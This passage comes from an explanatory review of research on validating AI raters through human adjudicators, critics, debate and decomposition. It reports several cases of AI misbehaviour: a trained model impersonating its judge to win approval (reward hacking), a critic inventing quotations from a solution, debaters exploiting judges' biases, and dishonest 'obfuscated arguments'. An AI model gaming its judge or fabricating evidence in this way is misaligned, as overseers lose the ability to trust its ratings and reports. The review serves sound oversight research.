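If the experts shared some mistakes with the ordinary raters, part of the human advantage on the low-confidence sentences would not be real. That advantage is about 30 sentences out of 280. Correcting a wrong label that the ordinary raters had matched and the AI rater had contradicted would take a point from the humans and give one to the AI rater, so 15 such labels would erase the advantage. Jain and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate, but experts probably make the most mistakes on the same sentences the AI rater was least sure about. The researchers expect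 this kind of study to become harder as models improve, and think new ways of obtaining reference labels may be necessary once nobody can tell an AI rater's work from an expert's.

Reference labels can inflate an AI rater's score if the people who produce them have seen its output. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured this on a subjective labeling task with 20 categories. On a measure that combines precision and recall, GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Some of those who saw the suggestions may have changed their minds for good reasons, but a team with only their labels would have rated GPT-4 far higher than a team with only the independent ones.

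Adding more adjudicators doesn't solve this problem if they all read the same critique. In a small trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who supervised one AI-written critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but if a shared critique does pull people towards one opinion, a vote among them is worth little more than a single judgment. The labeling project *WhoSaidIt* (2026) sensibly shows annotators the model's labels only after they have recorded their own. This preserves judgments that the model did not influence and lets researchers count how many annotators change their answers afterwards.

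### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Adjudicators could also do their own research instead of relying on what the AI provides. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 106 freelancers and 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants gave their initial view and then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without generative AI. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

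GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so anyone who accepted all its answers without doing any research would have scored 0.75. Participants with the research questions scored 0.73 on average, and those without scored 0.74, a difference that could easily be chance.

After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so the research had some value, but on average it still left them worse off on the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

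Their written explanations suggest why. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer, but a layperson may well find nothing against a wrong answer about surgery because they lack the training to recognize contrary evidence. One participant, whose confidence in a wrong answer had grown, reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what a person already believes. They recommend testing whether extra time helps or harms people who start from a mistaken belief.

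The experiment is a limited test of critiques because GPT-4's questions only showed people where to look, so participants still had to find the flaw themselves. The questions were also mediocre. For the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists judged only 39% of its research questions likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. A newer model might write better questions or name the flaw, but it would also make fewer mistakes, and subtler ones that a layperson would find harder to confirm.

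### When does a person improve on the AI?

Many studies outside fact-checking have compared people, AI systems and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They expressed differences in units of standard deviation to compare experiments with different scoring systems.

| Comparison | Average difference |
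|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than the person | −0.54 |

AI help usually improved people's performance, but a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to these results. The last row describes the situation of an adjudicator who knows less than the model.

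Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They cite experiments that used the same design for different tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%.

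Most of the AI systems in those experiments were not generative. In an update for generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same pattern. Across 171 results, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the figures, so the update faces the same validation problem as any other AI rater's work. The researchers audited 30 papers at each stage and had an AI agent from another model family check more, but they acknowledge that agreement between two agents does not establish accuracy.

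These averages cover very different tasks, and dividing the work as Jain and colleagues did might still succeed where ordinary collaboration fails. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by Jain, tested this on 3,957 questions on topics such as unsafe plans, deception and factual accuracy. Majority votes of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78%. This potential gain is larger than on most tasks because the researchers excluded any dataset on which their screening model scored 70% or more.

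Neither assisting people nor dividing the cases achieved much of the possible gain from human corrections. In one test, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet with short reasons, in random order and without Sonnet's preferred answer marked. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, but on the questions Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The share of all questions on which they could have corrected Sonnet therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7%. With a different kind of help from Gemini, people's accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell similarly, from 36.2% to 21.8%.

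Shi and colleagues also tested many rules for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the person or the AI, whichever was better. The models' confidence only moderately predicted whether their answers were right.

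These comparisons are not randomized, so the assisted and unassisted groups may have differed in other ways. On two datasets, the assisting models also lacked web search, while the AI they were compared with had it. This may explain why Sonnet's help reduced accuracy on one of them by 26 points. Still, the result makes Jain and colleagues' earlier success look harder to reproduce. That success may have depended on an AI rater whose confidence closely tracked its accuracy.

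Assisted people can improve on an AI rater only if they are more accurate than it on some cases and someone can identify those cases without knowing the answers. This requires people and the AI rater to make different mistakes. The assistance must also preserve that difference, which is the main argument for showing people evidence they can check instead of a verdict.

As AI raters improve, the first of these conditions may fail. Suppose an AI rater is right 90% of the time on the cases where it is least confident, and an assisted adjudicator is right 85% of the time on the same cases. The gain in the formula is then negative, and sending these cases to the adjudicator makes the labels less accurate on average. The adjudicator will still be right about some of the AI rater's errors, but nobody will be able to tell which of the disagreements those are.

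People could still contribute facts the AI rater can't access, such as what happened to a patient. Jain and colleagues also argue that people will remain the authority on human preferences, although a model could learn to predict well what people would say. Neither helps much with ordinary factual disputes where both sides have the same documents. The remaining hope in those disputes is that a critique can make the AI rater's mistake obvious enough for a less knowledgeable person to confirm.

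### Who checks the critic?

A critic is itself an AI rater, so someone has to validate it too. If the people it is supposed to help do this, the validation is circular, because they would have to judge the same work they need the critic's help to judge.

In CriticGPT's training, contractors ranked several critiques of the same code, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the second model scored highly. A critic trained this way could learn to make convincing objections that contractors cannot check. McAleese and colleagues recognized that contractors might struggle to verify obscure claims and might not notice important problems that a critique had missed.

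McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs into code and write down what they had done. The contractors could then tell whether a critique had found a planted bug without being better programmers than the critic. The test shows how often the critic misses planted bugs, but if the critic objects to something else, the contractor still has to decide whether that objection is sound. McAleese and colleagues also warn that planted bugs differ from the mistakes models make naturally, so a critic could be good at finding one kind and poor at finding the other.

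The evidence is harder to interpret outside the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second contractor reviewing "flawless" answers without a critique gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably found many real mistakes, but the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem, and a persuasive false objection would also have lowered the rating.

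Another proposal is to have models criticize the critiques. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests that each round moves a person's attention from details to more general principles, which are easier to judge. This could work when a critique contains a fallacy that becomes obvious once someone points it out. It is less promising when the dispute depends on a technical fact, because each new critique can make another claim about that fact that the person cannot check.

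People can check some of a critique's claims without trusting the critic, but other claims take expertise to judge. In an example from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, an AI reviewer objected that a method for simulating molecules could fail when two of its training examples were nearly identical. It quoted the relevant code and the software's documentation, and reported that a small test made the program crash. Anyone who can run the code can repeat that test without knowing any chemistry. But the reviewer also concluded that the method was too brittle for the reviewed paper's claims. That depends on how often such examples occur in practice, which takes a specialist to judge.

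Even specialists found this kind of checking difficult. When one scientist in that study called a criticism incorrect, a second usually disagreed. Their agreement on whether the reviewer had given enough evidence was also low by one common measure, at 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study's preferred measure, which corrects for chance in a way that suits data where almost every answer is the same, gives 0.86. An adjudicator from outside the subfield would presumably do worse.

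Claim-by-claim checking also works better for showing that an AI rater is wrong than for showing that it is right. If a critique says that the rater approved faulty code and the adjudicator makes the code crash, the rater has certainly made an error, however little the adjudicator knows. Counting such errors gives a minimum for the rater's error rate but no maximum, because a critic can miss flaws, or detect them without mentioning them, as the models of Saunders and colleagues did, and checking the claims in a critique does not reveal what it left out.

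## Does hearing two opposing AI arguments help the adjudicator more?

Debate gives an AI critic an opponent that gains by pointing out flaws the critic has invented or left unmentioned. In the version that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), two AI models see a question, each gives an answer, and they take turns making statements. A judge who may know far less than either model then decides which one won. The winner gets the reward during training, so each model learns to look for mistakes in the other's case.

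The method depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a model that defends a false answer is easy to beat, and both models do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. The judge only has to recognize a flaw that one debater has pointed out and the other has failed to rebut.

Debate suits some questions better than others. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives solving a system of equations as an easy case, because anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting it back in. Another of its examples, which of two immigration policies is more beneficial, has no similarly simple way to expose a wrong answer.

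Debate could also reduce deference. The health website could have one AI model argue for the AI rater's verdict and another for the fact-checker's, without telling the physician whose verdict is whose, so she couldn't defer to the AI rater even if she were inclined to. But this also withholds useful evidence. The AI rater is right in 82.6% of disputes in the worked example, so the physician, using the arguments and her own knowledge, would have to be right more often than that to do better than always siding with it.

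### Why the early results were mixed

Many early experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories, and hid the story from the judge. The debaters have read the story and can show the judge certified quotations from it, while a judge who guessed would be right half the time (Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*). *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared this with consultancy, where a single debater argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. With AI debaters, debate had no advantage (78% after debate, 80% after consultancy). *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first to show that training models to win debates could make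 the judge more accurate.

When the story is hidden from the judge, debate may help only by showing the judge the right quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added mathematics, coding and logic questions on which the AI judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy whenever the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. But compared with the judge answering alone, debate helped on the questions with a hidden text and gave mixed results on the others. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), concludes that debate without hidden information does not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly, and calls for experiments to test whether human judges are good enough.

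### Laypeople judging claims about technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 human judgments from five experiments. The questions covered ten technologies that most people know little about, such as bioprinting and nuclear fusion. Each question had one true and one false statement, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both, in three turns of up to 100 words per side. The participants, recruited online and told not to look anything up, chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

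One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. The first debater cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, and the US ban on civil supersonic flight in 1973. The second replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who has heard of Concorde can dismiss this at once, but one who hasn't is left with two confident assertions. (The reference label is also less clear-cut than it seems, since the US government did fund a supersonic airliner until Congress cancelled it in 1971. No expert in these fields had verified the statements.)

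In the main debate experiment, the share of the 92 people who were correct rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way.

People began below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues balanced the sample so that about half held a mistaken belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft do not exist. Random guessing after the debates would therefore have produced more than half of the improvement. But if people had merely become unsure and switched at random, corrections would have outnumbered new errors by about 1.4 to 1. The actual ratio was nearly 5 to 1, so the debates evidently did help some people. With only 92 people, however, the margin of error for the final score runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

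Consultancy, in which a person questions a single AI, did not improve accuracy. The 80 people who did this went from 51.3% correct to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had similarly found that debate led to more accurate judgments of COVID-19 claims than consultancy did, both for people with mainstream views and for skeptics. Among people with mainstream views who started wrong and stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy and 9.9% after debate.

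The comparison with consultancy favors debate more than it appears to. The debate group in Carro and colleagues' study started ten points lower and so had more room to improve, and the nine-point difference in final scores could be chance in groups this small. The consultant was also instructed to argue for the false statement half the time. An AI rater defends the answer it judges correct, so accepting everything it says would usually work much better than it could in this experiment. A fairer baseline is open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend.

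Combining people's verdicts improved accuracy. Carro and colleagues afterwards formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. When they weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, 65.3% of the groups were right, up from 45.8% before the debate. A simple majority vote gave 62.5%, only two groups fewer. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added no improvement. Larger panels might do better, but only on questions where most individuals would be right, since the vote will be wrong if most of the panel makes the same mistake.

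### How far this is from a usable label

Someone who settled the worked example's disputes correctly 57.6% of the time would produce reference labels that are about 89% correct, while the AI rater's own answers are 95% correct. The measured gap between the two raters would shrink from 15 points to 2.3. At the voting groups' accuracy of 65.3%, the labels would be 91% correct and the gap would be 4.6 points.

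By the same algebra, if the human rater is right 80% of the time, adjudicators who are right 57.6% of the time improve on the AI rater's answers only when the AI rater is less than about 84% accurate. An AI rater that weak would not need a special method of supervision, because many experts could still correct it.

In the debate experiment, people who started with the correct belief about the general topic reached 70% accuracy, while those who started with the mistaken belief reached 44%. A physician should therefore do better on a medical dispute than laypeople do on bioprinting, but the large effect of prior knowledge is discouraging for a method meant for people who lack it. Confidence helps somewhat in identifying correct verdicts. Across the debate and group experiments, the most confident 28% of judgments were right 75% of the time.

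### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI models as judges and found no consistent effect. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this could be chance. Three other commercial models hardly changed. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

All five commercial models were more accurate before any debate than the people were after it. Carro and colleagues think the relevant facts were probably in the models' training data. This would also explain why debate helped people more, since it gave them facts that they lacked and the AI judges mostly had already.

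The researchers also told some AI judges to adopt a mistaken belief and then put judges in panels. In panels made of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a correct view than a wrong one. Discussion helped only in panels that mixed models and personas.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a clearer pattern using tasks whose answers a program can check. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic decided whether to agree with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. The gains in the table come from the researchers' June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*. The last two columns show how often the judge had done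 its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in accuracy over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 10.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 10.8 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.6 | 99% | 98% |
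| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.3 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.6 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped on three of the five pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, the critic had little or no advantage, and the judge mostly summarized what the critic had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and because the critic's advantage and the judge's testing occurred in the same three pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more.

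Where debate helped, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rounds changed few verdicts. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, so a commenter on the update objected that the format was a grader with extra scaffolding rather than an adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that it is not adversarial. Their result therefore supports independent critiques more than it supports debate.

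The judges' scores were also within three points of the critic's own on the three successful pairs, on a measure that equally weights spotting correct and incorrect solutions. Copying the critic would have worked about as well as using the judge. In the update, Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judging is "rubber stamping". With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when it was wrong, although critics also tend to be wrong on harder questions.

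The update added mathematics, and the researchers now count gains on five of eight pairs. One of the new gains depends on the baseline. On the same measure, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.75 after debate and 0.68 after consultancy, but it also scored 0.75 when it saw only the proposed solution. Debate beat consultancy here only because the consultant's advocacy had misled the judge.

### Training models to debate

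Nobody had trained the debaters in these experiments to win. Training could make them better at exposing errors or at exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a Gemini model to write solutions that a smaller, fixed Gemini judge would accept, and used the correct answers only to measure progress.

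Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions eventually got worse. The model learned to impersonate the judge in comments, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned whatever share of the judge's votes the solution failed to get. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and solutions reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. A model that trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

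(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. That is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues reasonably attach more importance to how long the accuracy lasted, because without correct answers nobody can tell when to stop training.

In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. The researchers fixed this by penalizing critiques over a word limit, and they tested limits of up to 150 words. They think exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without such measures, but they acknowledge that a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error.

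Even with the limit, the critic did not learn to give honest advice. In some runs the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely conceded, because conceding earned nothing. It either pointed out real gaps or quibbled over the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. In that case a rebuttal round helped, unlike in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. Because such a critic objects to nearly everything, the mere fact that it objects is no evidence of an error. Only the content of an objection can help the adjudicator, who has to be able to check it.

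Another test casts more doubt on the idea that truth has an advantage. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, but it improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded it for classifying solutions itself, it learned to do so accurately, so it could tell which solutions were right without being able to convince the judge.

### Rhetoric and human judges

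Human judges also have weaknesses that a trained debater could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one of 68 AI-written debates about four detective stories. The judges had not read the story they were judging. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often blamed. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device: extra length, technical jargon, logical fallacies, or early framing meant to anchor the judge's view. The researchers gave the device to the truthful side in some versions and to the other side in the rest, leaving the opponent's speeches unchanged.

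Compared with using no device, the devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2. Moving a device from one side to the other would therefore change the result by about 17 points. The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was reliable on its own.

Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the device and none away from it, so the 8.6 points probably overstate the average effect of such devices. The figure is still a reasonable warning about training, because rewarding a model for winning also selects for whatever works on its judge, and training can test far more than 64 variations.

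The devices were also hard to notice. Only 30% of the judges who saw one could say afterwards which side had used it. Of those who could, 48% had agreed with that side, compared with 63% of those who couldn't. This difference may be partly because judges who had already rejected an argument were more inclined to call it biased.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story. The truthful side went first in two stories and second in the other two, so the two where it went first may just have been easier. A more hopeful finding has the same problem. Judges who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges, but some mysteries may have had more telling physical evidence.

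### Letting the models settle the dispute

If persuasion is the problem, one response is to stop rewarding it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used graduate-level questions on which two AI models disagreed and exactly one was right. In their method, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depended. After each exchange, either model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A much weaker AI judge read the discussion and answered the question. In the debate version, each model had to defend its original answer to the end.

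| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge after debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge after two separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after collaborative discussion | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger of the two models alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate by 13 points on average. Debate also did worse than showing the judge two arguments the models had written separately, so having the models answer each other made the judge less accurate. With a stronger judge, debate did slightly better than collaboration.

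The last row of the table is the most important for validation. A person who accepted the stronger model's first answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, more often than the judge was, on average, under any of the methods. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, working together, did improve on the stronger model by nearly three points. But the judge contributed almost nothing to that gain, because the two models nearly always ended up agreeing and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases.

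Jiang and colleagues see this insensitivity to the judge as a strength. It may be one for answering questions, but it is a serious defect in a method for validating an AI rater. More than a third of the questions still ended with a wrong answer, usually one that both models now agreed on, which the researchers call an "agreement trap". Before the discussion, the models' disagreement showed that one of them was wrong, but an agreement trap looks like any undisputed case, which adjudicators normally don't review. The method also assumes that both models are honest, and Jiang and colleagues say it would be as vulnerable as debate if they were not.

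### What human adjudicators could gain

The best evidence that debate helps human judges is that it corrected many more of Carro and colleagues' participants than it misled. It is unclear whether the opposition between the debaters caused this. Nobody in that study read a neutral summary of the same facts, so people may have improved just by learning facts such as Concorde's existence. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments, quoted evidence without advocacy also made people more accurate. A study that compared debate with plain evidence, using the same people and questions, would help validation teams more than another comparison of debate with a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

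The results for AI judges are hard to apply to people, but Elasky and colleagues' two conditions suggest where debate might work. The first is that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is true by definition when the adjudicator is outclassed. The second is that the judge checks what the critic says, which is realistic for claims that take little expertise to test, such as that a program crashes. On such claims, an adjudicator could do better than the critic by rejecting some of its false claims instead of copying its verdict. The AI judges did not do better than their critics, and none of these recent studies tested human judges on such tasks.

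The benefit there would be limited, since a program can often test such answers without an adjudicator. Adjudicators most need help with questions like whether a study's design supports its conclusion, but every experiment described here used questions with known answers so that the researchers could score the judge. Kenton and colleagues warn that plausible arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones outside mathematics. Two capable debaters can each describe a study's design accurately and disagree only about how much a weakness matters. Neither has said anything false for the other to refute, so the adjudicator has to decide how much the weakness matters with the same limited knowledge as before.

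## Can a case be divided into parts that the adjudicator can check?

An adjudicator who can't judge a whole case may still be able to judge parts of it. Decomposition means splitting a judgment into smaller questions, settling each one and combining the answers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI model writes a large change to a program and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. They narrow their disagreement step by step until it depends only on which version of a software library the company runs. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

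Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed training models this way in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, and called the method "iterated amplification". In the version that *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes as the most straightforward, a person answers questions with a model's help, developers train the model to imitate those answers, and the process repeats with the improved model. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification only on algorithmic tasks. The research organization Ought studied what it called "factored cognition", the broader idea that people can solve hard problems by combining small pieces of work done separately.

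### Summarizing a book nobody has read

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried decomposition on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A version of GPT-3 summarized each passage of a book, then summarized the summaries until one short summary remained. People trained the model by writing summaries and comparing pairs of summaries the model wrote. They judged each summary only against the text it summarized, so they didn't have to read the book. Collecting the same data from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

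To test the result, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and more than 15% scored 5, but the average was well below that of human-written summaries. Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single stage. The people who judged the later stages took the earlier summaries as given, so mistakes accumulated.

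Some mistakes in the summaries could not be detected from the summarized passage alone. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model, which saw only the passage, reported a marriage proposal. A person checking the summary against the passage could reasonably have approved it. Wu and colleagues also point out that a book can build up love or resentment through many small details, each too minor to appear in a chapter summary.

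When a model summarizes a novel in stages, a reader who doubts a fact in the final summary can trace it through the earlier summaries to the original passage. Newer models can read a whole novel at once and no longer need the intermediate summaries, but a person checking their work might. Splitting has also become common in fact-checking, where AI raters such as Google DeepMind's check an answer claim by claim.

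### False alarms add up

Suppose an adjudicator checks a 20-step solution to a physics problem and accepts it only if every step looks right. The adjudicator wrongly objects to 2% of correct steps, independently from step to step. If *f* is this false-alarm rate and *n* the number of steps, the share of fully correct solutions that the adjudicator rejects is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n* = 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

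Suppose also that the adjudicator objects to 80% of wrong steps.

| Solution | Chance of at least one objection |
|---|---|
| Fully correct | 33% |
| One wrong step | 86% (80% for the wrong step itself) |
| Every step correct, but together they don't establish the answer | 33% |

If half the disputed solutions are fully correct and half have one wrong step, this adjudicator settles about 77% of the disputes correctly. That is less than the 82.6% that always siding with the AI rater would get right in the earlier worked example. To reject only 5% of correct solutions, the adjudicator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per step.

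If an objection counts only when a second checker independently repeats it, adjudicators reject fewer correct solutions (less than 1%), but they also catch only 64% of wrong steps instead of 80%. They may reject more correct solutions in practice, because a correct step that confuses one checker may well confuse the other. The raters can also shorten the task by identifying the step they disagree about. An adjudicator who checks only that step has a 2% chance of a false alarm, but a rater who points to a correct step will lose even when the solution contains an error elsewhere.

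Checking each step separately doesn't help when every step is correct but the steps together don't establish the answer. The adjudicator objects to such a solution exactly as often as to a correct one, so the checks can't reveal the flaw. Asking the adjudicator whether the steps establish the answer may not help either, because this requires judging the whole solution, which the adjudicator may be unable to do.

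### Correct steps without the intended reasoning

AI models often produce solutions with this kind of gap. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines answers to science and mathematics problems that were correct but relied on guessing or searching at the step the problem was supposed to test. In chemistry, a model might recall a likely compound and confirm that it fits the data without ruling out other compounds. Every statement in such a solution can be true, so a checker looking for a wrong step may find nothing.

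A panel of AI models flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. Among answers that counted as correct on the harder problems, the share with shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1.

Ren and colleagues also told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts.

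The exact rates are uncertain. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts identified and flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered sound. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. With the same error rates, however, false alarms would outnumber misses if fewer than about 30% of solutions contained a shortcut, so the figures for the strongest models could be too high. The experts' labels could also be wrong, since only one expert judged each solution.

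Whether a shortcut matters depends on the purpose of the rating. One problem asked for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root to estimate their size, about 200,162, then tried nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was supposed to test number theory. The matching product still proves the answer is right, because a whole number has only one prime factorization. An AI rater that approves this solution is correct about the answer but wrong about whether the model showed the intended skill, so the adjudicator has to know which one the rating is for.

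### Errors that neither side can find

Decomposition can hide an error when a dishonest party chooses how to split the case. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* (2020) after running debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called these "obfuscated arguments", and as far as they could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they were studying.

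The dishonest debater first chooses a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and supports their answer, then defend it with further claims chosen the same way. If the answer is wrong, the argument soon includes false claims that look just like the true ones. An honest opponent can say only that each claim has some chance of being false.

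Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that the debaters cannot factor. A standard test shows that it has prime factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater denies this, claiming both that the number has no prime factor below some value X and that it has none above X. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false claim at this split and every later one could factor the number.

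But a dishonest opponent can make the same vague objection to a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases the judge is told that there is an error somewhere, and almost every step the judge checks is correct. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking 20 at random finds it only 2% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could learn to distrust arguments like the one about factors, because the test for primes is much easier to check than the claims about factors. They are more worried about the physics arguments, where they see no such difference.

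Honest arguments are harder to defend when the judge sometimes rejects correct claims. Barnes and Christiano mapped two honest physics arguments, and each had around 30 claims before it was half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater. If a judge wrongly rejected 1% of correct claims, about 26% of sound 30-claim arguments would fail.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can rely on this kind of checking only if an argument is small enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few of them. They add that experts are often justifiably 90% confident in something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check. An AI rater could likewise have good grounds for a rating that it cannot turn into checkable steps.

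### Betting on where the error is

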